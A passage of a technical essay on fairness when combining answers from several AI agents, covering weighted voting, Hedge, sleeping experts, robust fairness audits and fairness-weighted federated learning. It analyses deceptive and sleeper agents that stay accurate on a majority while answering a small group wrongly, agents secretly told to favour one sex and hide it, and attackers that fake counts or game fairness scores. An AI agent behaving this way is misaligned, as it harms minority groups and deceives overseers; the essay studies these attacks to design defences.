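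Equalized odds makes accuracy equal across groups for sick people and for healthy people, considered separately. It does not make overall accuracy equal, although Hardt and colleagues write that it makes accuracy equally high in all groups. The equalized-odds system makes more errors on group A because it misses sick people more often than it raises false alarms for healthy people, and group A has more sick people. The last system has the same overall error rate in both groups, but it misses sick people only in group A and raises false alarms only in group B.

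Better engineering cannot always remove such conflicts. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for systems that give each person a probability. One condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the disease. The average score in a group then equals its share of sick people. The other conditions are that sick people have the same average score y in both groups, and healthy people the same average score x. In the screening example, this gives

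0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 and 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the score must be perfect. If the disease were equally common in both groups, the two equations would be the same and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

Worst-group error is usually the most direct measure for an aggregator that must protect a minority group. A system can equalize error rates by serving the better-off group worse, but this helps no one and does not improve worst-group error. However, worst-group error is hard to measure when groups are small. With 50 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If a designer compares many small groups, one may have the highest measured error rate just by chance.

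### How a deceptive agent can improve the average

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and that 90% of questions concern group A and 10% concern group B. Three honest agents are each right 80% of the time on each group, and their errors are independent. A fourth, deceptive agent is always right on questions about A and always wrong on those about B.

Without the deceptive agent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of the cases in each group. The deceptive agent is right on 90% of all cases, so the log-odds rule gives it a weight of 2.20, compared with 1.39 for each honest agent.

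On group A, the deceptive agent and one honest agent have a combined weight of 3.58, which beats the 2.77 of the other two. The vote is therefore wrong only if all three honest agents are wrong:

0.2³ = 0.8%.

On group B, the same arithmetic lets the deceptive agent win with the help of one honest agent that happens to be wrong. The vote is right only if all three honest agents are right, so the error rate is

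1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 48.8% = 5.6%. Adding the deceptive agent nearly halves the average error but makes the system little better than a coin toss for group B.

| Agents and weights | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents, equal weights | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All four agents, equal weights, ties broken at random | 5.6% | 29.6% | 8.0% |
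| All four agents, weights from overall accuracy | 0.8% | 48.8% | 5.6% |
| Same weights on A, deceptive agent ignored on B | 0.8% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

Learning the weights makes the system better on average than an equal vote, but much worse for group B. Hedge would do even more harm because it would eventually follow the deceptive agent. Its error rate on group B would approach 100% while its regret stayed low.

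A deceptive agent can harm a smaller group more easily, because errors on that group hurt the agent's record less. Only the size of group B varies in the next table.

| Group B's share of cases | Deceptive agent's weight | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 48.8% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 100% | 1.0% |

At 25%, the deceptive agent weighs less than an honest agent and can never change the result. At 1%, it outweighs all three honest agents together, so group B always gets the wrong answer. By overall error alone, this system would still rank best of the three.

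The remedy is to give the deceptive agent zero weight on group B, which restores the 10.4% error rate there and keeps the gain on group A. Neither group is then worse off than with the honest agents alone, and worst-group error is the same. A requirement of equalized error rates would still count against this remedy, because group A now has a lower error rate than group B.

The owner must know which group each case belongs to and have labelled cases from each group. A random sample of 25 labelled cases contains 2.5 from group B on average, and none 7% of the time. Oversampling group B would avoid this problem. Some online methods also keep separate weights for each group and bound the regret in each.

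An honest agent whose training data misrepresented group B could produce the same figures.

### Gaps without a deceptive agent

A team can be less accurate on one group than on another even if each of its agents is equally accurate on both. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on both groups. If their errors are independent on group A but identical on group B, a majority vote will be wrong 10.4% of the time on group A and 20% of the time on group B.

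Studies of older image models found that combining networks can help either disadvantaged or advantaged groups more. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) combined networks that shared the same design and training data. Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the classes that a single network handled worst kept rising with up to 50 networks. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found tasks on which combining networks helped the advantaged group more. It links this to differences in how much the networks disagreed on each group, the same mechanism as in the three-agent example.

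Discussion between language models is another source of change. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three different models make yes-or-no predictions about people. Twelve teams predicted whether 488 people in the Adult Income dataset earned more than $50,000, and eight teams predicted whether 763 customers in the German Credit dataset were a high credit risk. No agent was told to deceive.

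Each team used two forms of discussion. In one, called Memory, agents read everything the others had written and suggested refinements. In the other, Collective Refinement, each agent wrote a draft alone before reading the others' drafts. The discussion lasted up to five rounds and stopped when all three agents agreed, which they almost always did.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the Adult Income teams, in percentage points.

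| Team | Each model alone | Memory | Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first team had a wider gap than any of its members, and the second had a narrower gap than any of its members. The third matched its least biased member in one form of discussion and fell between its members in the other. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's gap can't be predicted from its members' gaps, so a bank must test the whole system. This advice is sound, though some of the variation may be due to chance. With 488 people and accuracy near 80%, a single gap has a standard error of at least 3.6 points. Comparisons between a team and its members are more precise than that because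 all were tested on the same people, but a rise of two points is still weak evidence.

Across all teams, discussion usually narrowed the accuracy gap slightly. Compared with a member's gap, the median change was −3% on Adult Income and −8% on German Credit. Madigan and colleagues put more emphasis on the rare large increases, which left a team's gap up to ten times a member's.

These extreme figures are less alarming than they look, because each compares the team with only one of its members. Grok 4 alone had a gap of 2.3 points in precision, the share of yes answers that are right. Its team with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 25.6 points after a Memory discussion, 11 times as large. But Claude alone had a gap of 27.7 points. The team had moved towards a more biased member, so discussion need not have created any new bias. Most of the Adult Income teams had accuracy gaps within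 or below the range of their members' gaps.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) studied chains of agents, again with no deceiver. The agents read 70 scenarios, such as visa decisions and organ transplants, and divided a probability of 1 among three candidates of different ages, genders and races. Each agent saw the reasoning of the agents before it. The researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is lowest when all three probabilities are equal, to measure how unequal they were.

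Inequality grew along the chain for all eight models tested. Giving the agents different professions didn't stop this, nor did adding an agent to criticise the reasoning, though the critic sometimes reduced inequality for one step. Li and colleagues also connected four densely linked blocks of agents in series. Inequality after the last block was 2.04 times that of the first agent with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

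A higher Gini coefficient means that the agents favour one candidate more strongly, which may or may not be unfair, since the coefficient would also rise if they became surer of a well-founded choice. Over all the scenarios, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents tended to choose younger people, women and Black people, which is a better sign of group bias. But the prompts asked agents to consider age, race and gender, so this preference is partly a response to the question. Neither measure is an error rate, because the scenarios have no correct answer.

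In one visa scenario, adding a sentence saying that young people often achieve innovations made the first agent strongly favour the youngest candidate, and later agents reinforced its choice. The sentence is closer to an argument for the youngest candidate than to a neutral statement, as Li and colleagues describe it, but the result still shows that one retrieved sentence can affect a whole chain of agents. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that stereotypes generally increased when agents communicated more densely or competed with each other.

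### When interaction amplifies or suppresses a bias

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) biased some agents by secretly telling them to favour one sex in borderline cases, stay accurate and keep the instruction hidden. These agents are close to deceptive ones, unlike those of Madigan and colleagues.

The task was to predict which secondary school students would fail a course in mathematics or Portuguese. In the full system, one agent summarises patterns in the data and another uses the summary to predict each student's result. A conventional statistical model, which never receives the biased instruction, makes its own prediction. If the two predictions agree, the system uses the statistical model's probability, and if they differ, a judge agent decides.

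Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, counts how far the instruction moves predictions in the intended direction:

(b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o).

Here b is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and r is the rate with it, for the favoured group f and the other group o. For example, if predicted failures fall from 30% to 10% among girls and rise from 30% to 35% among boys, the strength is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Subtracting the rates without the instruction removes any gap that already existed between the groups.

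The table gives the results for mathematics when the instruction favoured female students. The row of sums gives the result we would expect if the three effects were additive.

| Agents with the instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agent only | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Summary agent only | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.087 |
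| Judge only | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| Sum of the three | 0.070 | 0.184 | 0.188 | 0.128 | 0.194 |
| All three agents together | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.366 | 0.083 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the separate effects. This fits the result for Gemini 3, whose combined effect was almost twice the sum. GPT-5.4's combined effect also exceeded the sum, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty because the test set had only 79 students. For the other three models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

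Whether the system appears to reduce bias also depends on the baseline. A biased prediction agent working alone had a bias strength of 0.387 with Gemini 3, 0.296 with Qwen and 0.290 with DeepSeek. Compared with this baseline, the full system reduced the bias for four of the five models, even when all its language model agents were biased.

Most of the protection came from the statistical model. When only the prediction agent was biased, the full system reduced the average strength by 74% compared with a system without the statistical model or judge. The protection weakened when all the agents were biased, because the biased predictions disagreed with the statistical model more often and those cases went to a biased judge. An independent predictor therefore helps most when the judge is also independent.

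A single agent was easier to bias in favour of the sex that already passed more often, which was female students in mathematics and male students in Portuguese. It may therefore be easiest for a deceptive agent to widen a gap that already exists in the data.

### Why removing outliers can remove a minority's data

The people who check a system for unfairness can also disagree for honest reasons. Suppose five auditors measure how often a lending model approves applicants from group B. Four of them each see 5 of 10 applicants approved (50%). The fifth works in a poorer region and sees 32 of 160 approved (20%). The median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 are both 50%, because both rules discard the fifth auditor's rate. But that auditor saw most of the applicants, and the model approved only 52 of all 200, or 26%.

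Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, designed AUDITOPUS for this situation. Several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, test the same language model on their own private cases. They share only four counts, namely how many cases they tested from each group and how many of those got a positive answer. Adding up everyone's counts gives the gap in demographic parity for all the cases together:

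(positive answers for A / cases from A) − (positive answers for B / cases from B).

Some auditors may secretly work for the model's provider and invent counts that make an unfair model look fair. The other auditors can't check the counts because they never see the cases. A strange report could come from a liar or from an honest auditor with an unusual population.

AUDITOPUS therefore compares each auditor with its own past reports. Auditors review the same number of cases in each round, so none can dominate the total with one huge report. An honest auditor draws its cases at random from a fixed collection, so its results should vary only by chance. An attacker's results will vary more if it keeps adjusting its counts to cancel the honest ones.

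For each new report, the program checks the share of cases from group A and the rate of positive answers in each group. It measures how far each count s is from what the auditor's earlier reports predict:

z = (s − mp) / √(mp(1 − p)),

where m is the number of cases and p is the rate estimated from the earlier reports. The suspicion score S is the largest of the three distances, ignoring their signs, with a maximum of 8. The report gets a weight of 1 / (1 + S)², which later behaviour cannot change.

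Suppose an auditor first reports a positive rate of 50% for group A and then claims that all 150 new cases were positive. The distance is 75 / √37.5 = 12.2, so the score S is 8 and the weight is 1/81. An honest report typically has a score slightly above 1, which also lowers its weight, but only to about a fifth.

In the main experiments, 20 honest auditors tested a Llama model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Between 1 and 19 attackers joined them, so up to 49% of the auditors were adversarial. The model counted as fair if the measured gap was at most 5 percentage points. The true gaps were 27.2 points in the very unfair case, 14.8 in the moderate case and 6.3 in the nearly fair case. The table shows how often the attackers made the model pass.

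| Method | Very unfair | Moderately unfair | Nearly fair | Average error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 97% | 100% | 15.8 points |
| Median | 5% | 46% | 20% | 13.5 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0% | 71% | 53% | 9.0 points |
| AUDITOPUS | 0% | 0% | 9% | 3.4 points |

Even with no attackers, the median passed the moderately unfair model in 15% of runs and the trimmed mean in 20%, because they discarded or underweighted honest auditors with unusual populations. AUDITOPUS never passed the very unfair or moderately unfair model, even with 19 attackers, but it then passed the nearly fair model in 20% of runs because a shift of 1.3 points was enough for it to pass.

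Demographic parity is a debatable standard for this task. In the very unfair case, the model read people's biographies and labelled 30% of the women and 2.8% of the men as nurses. If more of the women really were nurses, a perfect classifier would also show a gap. Biswas and colleagues note that their method can measure equalized odds instead when auditors know the correct answers.

The attackers also acted separately and readjusted their counts in every round, which is the behavior the test is designed to catch. An attacker that repeated the same invented counts would look more consistent than an honest auditor, whose results vary by chance. If it claimed 150 positive answers out of 150 for group A and none out of 150 for group B in each of ten rounds, its weight would then be about 0.7. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade such tests, but reply that such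 an attacker could no longer adapt to the honest reports. The attacker may not need to adapt, because the honest total stabilizes as cases accumulate.

The test can also penalise honest auditors whose populations change. Suppose a hospital has tested equal numbers from both groups and then begins to treat more people from group B, so that only 90 of its next 300 cases come from group A. Its suspicion score would be 6.9, and its new report would get a weight of about 1.6%, even though the report would cover more cases from group B.

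## Giving each group its own guarantee

An audit can show that an aggregator serves one group badly, but it doesn't correct the weights that cause the problem. The aggregator can keep separate weights for each group if it learns the correct answer after each case and knows which group the case concerns. An agent's good record on one group then no longer hides a bad record on another. How well this protects a group depends largely on how many cases the group has and whether the agents are honest.

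### Fair agents can form an unfair system

Blum and colleagues ask whether an aggregator stays fair when each of its agents is fair on its own, meaning that each agent meets the chosen definition of fairness whatever cases arrive. The cases arrive online, one at a time and in any order, so early cases may not resemble later ones. The aggregator must also have no regret, meaning that over a long run its average error is no higher than that of the best single agent.

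If the cases were drawn at random from a fixed population, these premises would make the task easy. The aggregator could identify the best agent from an early sample and follow it, and the system would be as fair as that agent. Any unfairness in the examples therefore comes from the order of the cases.

Their first example concerns equalized odds, which requires false negative and false positive rates to each be equal across groups. Groups A and B each make up half of the cases. Agent 1 always answers no. Agent 2 is wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time, regardless of the group or the correct answer. Each agent on its own satisfies equalized odds.

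| Part of the run | Correct answers for A | Correct answers for B | Agent 1's error | Agent 2's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | All no | Half yes, half no | 25% | Just over 25% |
| Second half | All yes | Half yes, half no | 75% | Just over 25% |

Agent 1 is slightly better in the first half, so a no-regret aggregator has to follow it nearly all the time. It can't follow agent 2 instead, because if every later answer turned out to be no, agent 1 would make no more mistakes and the aggregator would never catch up. In the second half, the aggregator switches to agent 2.

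All of group A's yes cases fall in the second half of the run, when the aggregator misses about 25% of them. Group B's yes cases are spread over the whole run. The aggregator misses nearly all of them in the first half and about 25% in the second, so group B's false negative rate is 62.5%. That is 37.5 percentage points higher than group A's, although the groups are the same size and have the same share of yes cases.

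This aggregator ignores group membership, but separate Hedge weights for each group would not solve the problem. On group B, agent 2 is clearly better from the start, so the false negative rate falls to 25%. On group A, agent 1 makes no mistakes in the first half and builds a lead that takes a third of the second half to disappear. The false negative rate on A is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 25% = 50%, so group A now has the higher rate instead of group B.

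Blum and colleagues prove that no way of using group membership solves the problem in general. In their construction, one agent always answers yes and the other always answers no. For the first 1% of the run, every correct answer for the majority group is no. The correct answer for the minority group is yes only when the aggregator gives the always-no agent about 99% of the weight or more. An aggregator that never gave it that much weight would keep making mistakes that the always-no agent avoids. The aggregator therefore has to reach that weight, and it misses about 99% of the minority group's yes cases. Afterwards, the majority's correct answers are all yes and the minority's are all no. If the minority group supplies 10% of the cases, the theorem gives a gap of at least 43 percentage points between the two groups' false negative rates.

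This second construction is less worrying than the first, which needs only an unlucky order, such as a disease that reaches one group later than the other. In the second, the minority group's yes cases all fall in the first 1% of the run, so they make up at most about 1% of its cases. The correct answers also depend on the aggregator's weights, whereas a patient's disease does not. But an attacker who chose which questions to submit could produce a similar pattern.

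### Why separate weights preserve equal error rates

In the first example, separate weights give both groups an overall error rate of 25%. Group A's rate is 25% because the aggregator makes no mistakes in the first half and misses half of the yes cases in the second. With shared weights, the rates were 12.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B.

Blum and colleagues prove that this works whenever each agent has equal error rates on the groups. They use a version of Hedge that multiplies an agent's weight by (1 − η) after a wrong answer. Let L be the aggregator's expected number of errors on a group, L* the best agent's number, and N the number of agents. Then

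(1 − 4η)L* ≤ L ≤ (1 + η)L* + (ln N)/η.

The right-hand side is the usual regret bound. The left-hand side follows because the total weight is at most N times the best agent's weight. Hedge therefore does neither much worse nor much better than the best agent. That agent has the same error rate on every group, so Hedge's error rates on the groups must be close to each other.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. To limit the gap to α, the proof sets η to α/6 and requires

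36 × ln N / α²

cases from each group. With ten agents, this is about 8,300 cases for a gap of 10 points and 33,000 for a gap of 5 points. The actual gap may become small much sooner.

A single set of weights can fail badly even when each agent has equal error rates. Suppose two agents answer 1,000 questions, and exactly one agent is right on each question.

| Questions | Group | Agent that is right |
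|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | A | Agent 1 |
| 251–500 | B | Agent 2 |
| 501–750 | A | Agent 2 |
| 751–1,000 | B | Agent 1 |

Each agent is wrong on half of each group's questions. Agent 1 quickly gains weight during the first block, so group A gets good answers. It keeps its lead through almost all of the second block, when it is wrong about group B. The agents have equal weight again by question 501, and the same thing happens with their roles reversed. With η = 0.1, Hedge is wrong on about 3% of group A's questions and 97% of group B's, yet its regret over the whole run is only about one error.

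Separate weights would give both groups an error rate of 50%. That is a large improvement for B, but A loses nearly all its advantage.

### The remedy for sleepers can create a gap

Methods with low shifting regret, such as Fixed Share, recover quickly when a trusted agent starts to deceive. But they can outperform the best single agent, so the equality proof does not apply to them. That proof relies on Hedge not outperforming the best single agent.

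Suppose an honest agent and a sleeper are each wrong on 20% of each group's cases. Their errors occur at random, except that on group A the sleeper is right on the first 80% of cases and wrong on the rest. With separate Hedge weights for each group, the sleeper leads on A until the end of the run. Hedge therefore follows it on A throughout, and the error rate is about 20% on both groups.

An aggregator with low shifting regret follows the sleeper on A for the first 80% of the cases and then switches to the honest agent. Its error rate on A approaches 20% × 20% = 4%. On B, switching doesn't help at any point, so the error rate stays at about 20%, and protecting against the sleeper has created a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups.

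Blum and colleagues prove that the gap can approach 50 points for any algorithm with low shifting regret, even with separate weights for each group. They conclude that an algorithm must be "good but not too good" to preserve equality. In the sleeper example, however, group A has fewer errors than under Hedge and group B has the same number, so a designer would need a strong reason to prefer Hedge's equal result.

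### When one agent is not fair alone

A deceptive agent can make the first premise false. One example is the agent described earlier, which is always right on group A and always wrong on group B, working with honest agents that are right 80% of the time on both groups.

With separate weights for each group, the aggregator learns to follow the deceptive agent on A and an honest one on B. Its error rate approaches 0% on A and 20% on B. Group B does as well as it would with its best honest agent, but the groups' error rates are unequal.

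This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the aggregator's gap to α + κ when the agents' error rates differ between groups by up to κ. For the deceptive agent κ is 100 points, so the limit allows any gap. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover agents that nobody has checked for fairness.

The owner could restore equality by ignoring the deceptive agent on group A too. If 900 of 1,000 cases concern A, this adds 180 errors on A and prevents none on B.

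Checking agents in advance would also be difficult. Madigan and colleagues tested individual models on income data and found accuracy gaps of about 8 to 16 points between men and women, so a strict test might exclude every available model. A sleeper could also pass the test and discriminate later.

### Equal treatment or the best available treatment

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argue that many groups want accurate answers more than equal ones. In medicine, equality could require deliberately giving the majority worse treatment because there is too little data to treat a minority well. A loan can also harm a borrower who cannot repay it, so borrower and lender both benefit from an accurate decision.

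They propose a different standard, under which a system is unfair to a group if some available rule would serve that group significantly better. Meeting this standard also gives each group a reason to stay, because the average gain from leaving and running its own system with the agents it knows about would shrink towards zero as the number of cases grew.

The weakness of this standard is that it depends on which agents are available. If every agent is wrong on 5% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's, an aggregator can have no regret on either group while the gap between their error rates stays at 35 percentage points. Comparing the two error rates would reveal this problem, and the owner could then look for an agent that makes fewer errors on group B.

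Equality also matters more when people compete or when their interests conflict with the system's goal. Blum and Lykouris accept that checking for equality can reveal unfairness in predictions of reoffending, where a defendant may not want an accurate prediction. When the number of jobs is fixed, better decisions for group A could leave fewer jobs for group B.

Equal error rates can hide discrimination. Blum and colleagues imagine two equally large groups of college applicants, with half of each group qualified. A racist official who admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other has a 50% error rate on both.

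For medical answers or everyday advice, the best available treatment is the better target, but the owner should still measure the gap between the groups.

### Sleeping experts for overlapping groups

Keeping separate weights for each group is simple when every person belongs to exactly one group. But a person can be both over 70 and a speaker of a regional dialect, and the two groups' weights may favour different agents. Keeping separate weights for every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 overlapping groups have over a million possible combinations, and most would have very few cases.

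Blum and Lykouris use sleeping experts, an older method for agents that answer only some questions. The aggregator makes one copy of each agent for every group and another copy for the whole population. A copy is awake only when a question concerns its group, so a question from an elderly dialect speaker wakes the copies for the elderly, for dialect speakers and for everyone. The aggregator follows one of the awake copies, chosen at random according to their weights.

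One suitable algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, keeps two numbers for each copy. R is the aggregator's total loss minus the copy's total loss, counted only while the copy was awake. C is the sum of the absolute differences between their losses on those cases. The weight is

½ [Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)],

where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / 3C). If C = 20, a copy that has made 10 fewer errors than the aggregator has a weight of about 1.6. A copy that has done equally well has a weight of 0.008, and one that has made at least one error more has a weight of zero. An agent can therefore have a large weight for one group and none for another.

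Blum and Lykouris prove that the regret on group g is at most a constant times

√(T(g) log N),

where T(g) is the number of cases from the group and N is the number of copies. With 10 agents and 20 groups, N is 10 + 20 × 10 = 210. The bound holds for all the groups at once, and a similar bound holds for the whole population. Like the bound for ordinary Hedge, it allows the agents to lie, collude and change their behaviour.

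Each copy can represent any fixed rule, not just a single agent. In the deception example, suppose the three honest agents make independent errors. Their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time on group B, about half as often as any one of them. The owner doesn't know which agents are honest, but can include the vote of every nonempty subset of the four agents, which gives 15 rules. The aggregator's error rate on B then approaches 10.4% instead of 20%, and its error rate on A still approaches zero.

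The guarantee covers only the groups on the owner's list. Suppose the elderly and dialect speakers are both listed, and elderly dialect speakers make up 10% of each group. A deceptive agent that is always wrong about them and right about everyone else has an error rate of 10% in each listed group, compared with 20% for an honest agent. The bound allows the aggregator to follow the deceptive agent every time, which would give elderly dialect speakers only wrong answers. Adding them to the list would fix this, but someone would first have to recognize that they need their own guarantee.

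Whether the guarantee is possible also depends on how errors are counted. Blum and Lykouris prove that it is impossible in general if each group wants to minimise the average of its false positive and false negative rates. In their example, two groups share 20% of their members. The correct answer is yes for everyone only in A and no for everyone only in B. It is also yes for half of the shared members, but nothing predicts which half. Each group has a rule that achieves an average of 5.6% for its own members, but any single rule leaves at least one group with an average of 25% or more. This is because all of A's no cases and all of B's yes cases are among the shared members, so a wrong yes there raises A's average much more than B's.

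### Small groups are protected last

Dividing the bound by T(g) gives the average regret per case, √(log N / T(g)). The table uses natural logarithms and ignores the constant.

| Cases from the group | 10 rules in total | 10 agents and 20 groups (210 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 15% | 23% |

If the best agent is wrong 20% of the time, a group with 100 cases could have an error rate of 35% without violating the bound in the middle column. A group that supplies 1% of the cases reaches 10,000 cases only after the system has handled a million. These figures are worst-case limits, and the aggregator often learns faster when one agent is much better than the rest. But a deceptive agent can target a small group and do its damage during this early period.

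Starting a small group's weights from the agents' records on larger groups helps when agents are about equally good on all groups, but it also lets the deceptive agent use its record on a larger group to mislead a smaller one. If group B's weights started from 900 correct answers about group A, the deceptive agent could give 225 wrong answers about B before losing its lead, as many as a sleeper with the same record could.

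Adding more rules also increases the second term in the limit on a group's error rate, but it can reduce the first term by more. With the four agents alone, the limit for group B after 1,000 of its cases is 20% + 3.7% = 23.7%. With the 15 votes, it is 10.4% + 5.2% = 15.6%.

Small groups face another difficulty when the system learns the correct answer only after saying yes. A bank, for example, finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Blum and Lykouris study several ways to collect feedback in such cases. One method divides the run into blocks and obtains the correct answer for one random case in each. With a million cases in blocks of 100, this gives 10,000 answers, of which about 100 concern a group that supplies 1% of the cases. With ten rules, as before, the limit on that group's average regret rises from 1.5% to 15%. The bounds for their other methods don't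 depend on the total number of cases in this way, but they have larger exponents and grow faster with the number of groups.

### How an agent can game a fairness score

Some systems set participants' weights according to fairness, which gives a deceptive participant something else to manipulate. The clearest evidence comes from federated learning, in which organisations such as banks train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each organisation, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. The server usually weights each client's changes in proportion to the size of its data.

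Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, adjust these weights using the equal opportunity gap, the difference between two groups' true positive rates. In each round, client k measures the gap F_k on its own data and compares it with the gap F for all the clients' data. Its unnormalised weight changes to

w_k − β(|F − F_k| − average of |F − F_j| over all clients).

Clients gain weight if their gap is close to the overall one and lose weight if it is far from it, at a speed set by the parameter β. The idea is that a client whose gap is typical can help correct the unfairness. But if the overall gap is large, a client with the same large gap gains weight, and a perfectly fair client may lose weight.

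Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, prove that an attacker can exploit this rule by training its model so that its gap matches the overall one. In one of their calculations, with two honest clients whose gaps were 0.10 and 0.85, the attacker had all of the weight after four rounds. Their own rule, Fairis, uses each client's gap directly and gives client k a weight proportional to

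η − F_k,

where F_k is now between 0 and 1, and η is slightly above 1. (This η is not a learning rate.) With η = 1.01, clients with gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 get 9%, 44% and 47% of the weight. A larger gap always means less weight if the other gaps stay the same, and no client's weight falls to zero. The server also limits the size of each client's changes, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a small weight by sending enormous ones.

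The attack on FairFed was much weaker in practice. An attacker that keeps matching the overall gap ends up with the average gap of the honest clients, so it can discriminate only as much as they already do. On a German credit dataset, the attacker's weight rose from 34.2% to 34.9%, but its gap was only 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it tried to discriminate as much as possible. On two other datasets, the attacker never matched the overall gap.

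The next table shows the results when one of three clients tried to discriminate as much as possible. Each cell gives the attacker's weight, then the average gap of the honest clients' models.

| Dataset | Equal weights | FairFed | Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 33.3%, 0.420 | 38.0%, 0.356 | 0.5%, 0.386 |
| Taiwanese credit | 33.3%, 0.542 | 0%, 0.466 | 4.8%, 0.409 |
| Adult income | 33.3%, 0.479 | 18.0%, 0.499 | 18.3%, 0.510 |

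Fairis greatly reduced the attacker's weight on the two credit datasets, but this did not always make the honest clients' models fairer. On the German data, FairFed gave the attacker 76 times as much weight as Fairis did, yet the honest clients had a smaller fairness gap under FairFed. These results are averages of three runs, so small differences mean little.

The attacks in the table also reduced the attacker's accuracy by 8 to 25 points, which would make the attacker easy to detect. A weaker attack on the Taiwanese data reduced accuracy by only about half a point, and Fairis lowered that attacker's weight from 33.3% to 19.8%. On the Adult data, Fairis gave weaker attackers slightly more than an equal share, up to 34.3%, because the honest clients' gaps were even larger. Judging each client by its own gap prevents an attacker from avoiding a penalty by staying near the average, but it also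 gives more weight to an attacker that is less unfair than the other clients.

Fairis depends on clients reporting their gaps honestly. If the client with a gap of 0.85 reported a gap of zero, its weight would rise from 9% to 38%. Trivedi and colleagues call this the sharpest limitation of their work. Checking who sent a score is not enough, because the sender could still have sent a false one.

Scores can mislead even when clients report them honestly. Suppose one client has 99 qualified applicants from group A and one from group B, and approves them all. Another has one from A and 99 from B, and rejects them all. Each client approves both groups at the same rate, so it reports a gap of zero. Across both clients, however, the approval rate for qualified applicants is 99% in group A and 1% in group B.

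These experiments are about training a shared model, not combining agents' answers. Unlike the server in federated learning, an aggregator's owner can measure every agent's error rates itself on labelled cases from each group, so it doesn't have to trust a score that the agent reports. A sleeper could still behave well on those cases.

### What exists for language model agents

No published system for language model agents appears to come with a proof that it both resists deceptive agents and limits each group's error or regret. Existing systems usually address one of the two problems.

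The reputation systems address deception, but they don't give any group of people a separate guarantee. The systems by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues score agents on their contributions or answers. In the decentralised system by Li and colleagues, an agent combines its own experience of a peer with reports from others. It gives priority to its own experience, so false reports can't easily ruin an honest agent's reputation.

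*APPA* (2026) trains a shared language model on the preferences of several groups and gives more weight to groups that the model has served poorly in the past, unless all groups are already about equally satisfied. The method is not designed to detect a participant that falsely reports dissatisfaction to gain influence.

The fairness audit by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to covering both problems. When 23% of the auditors were adversarial, it measured the gap with an error of 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with up to 26 points for other robust methods. But the audit protects only this measurement, not the answers people receive.

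In theory, sleeping-experts algorithms already provide much of the missing guarantee, because their bound for each group holds even if most of the agents are deceptive. A designer could collect the agents' answers before the agents see one another's, then keep a copy of each agent for every group. This would require trustworthy feedback after each case and, for each group, at least one agent or vote that serves it well.

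## How far the guarantees transfer to new settings

The sleeping-experts bound limits an aggregator's errors for each listed group, but only over the cases it has already handled. Future users need assurance that the learned weights will also work on new cases. Whether they do depends on what has changed since the aggregator learned them.

### What can change

Suppose a health advice service learned how to weight its agents' answers from last year's questions. The mildest change it can face is new cases of the same kind, with the same sorts of patients asking the same sorts of questions. It may also face a new task, such as planning diets instead of checking drug interactions, or a new attack, if a deceptive agent tells different lies or starts lying after a year of honest answers. The mix of models changes when a supplier updates one of the agents, and the population changes when a clinic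 opens in another region. Even if nothing changes over time, a deployed system can differ from the one in the theorem because feedback arrives late and programs misread answers.

The table pairs the main guarantees with the assumptions behind them.

| Guarantee | Assumption that carries it | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A majority vote beats a single agent | Errors are independent, and each agent is right more than half the time | The models share a misconception, or the task is too hard for most of them |
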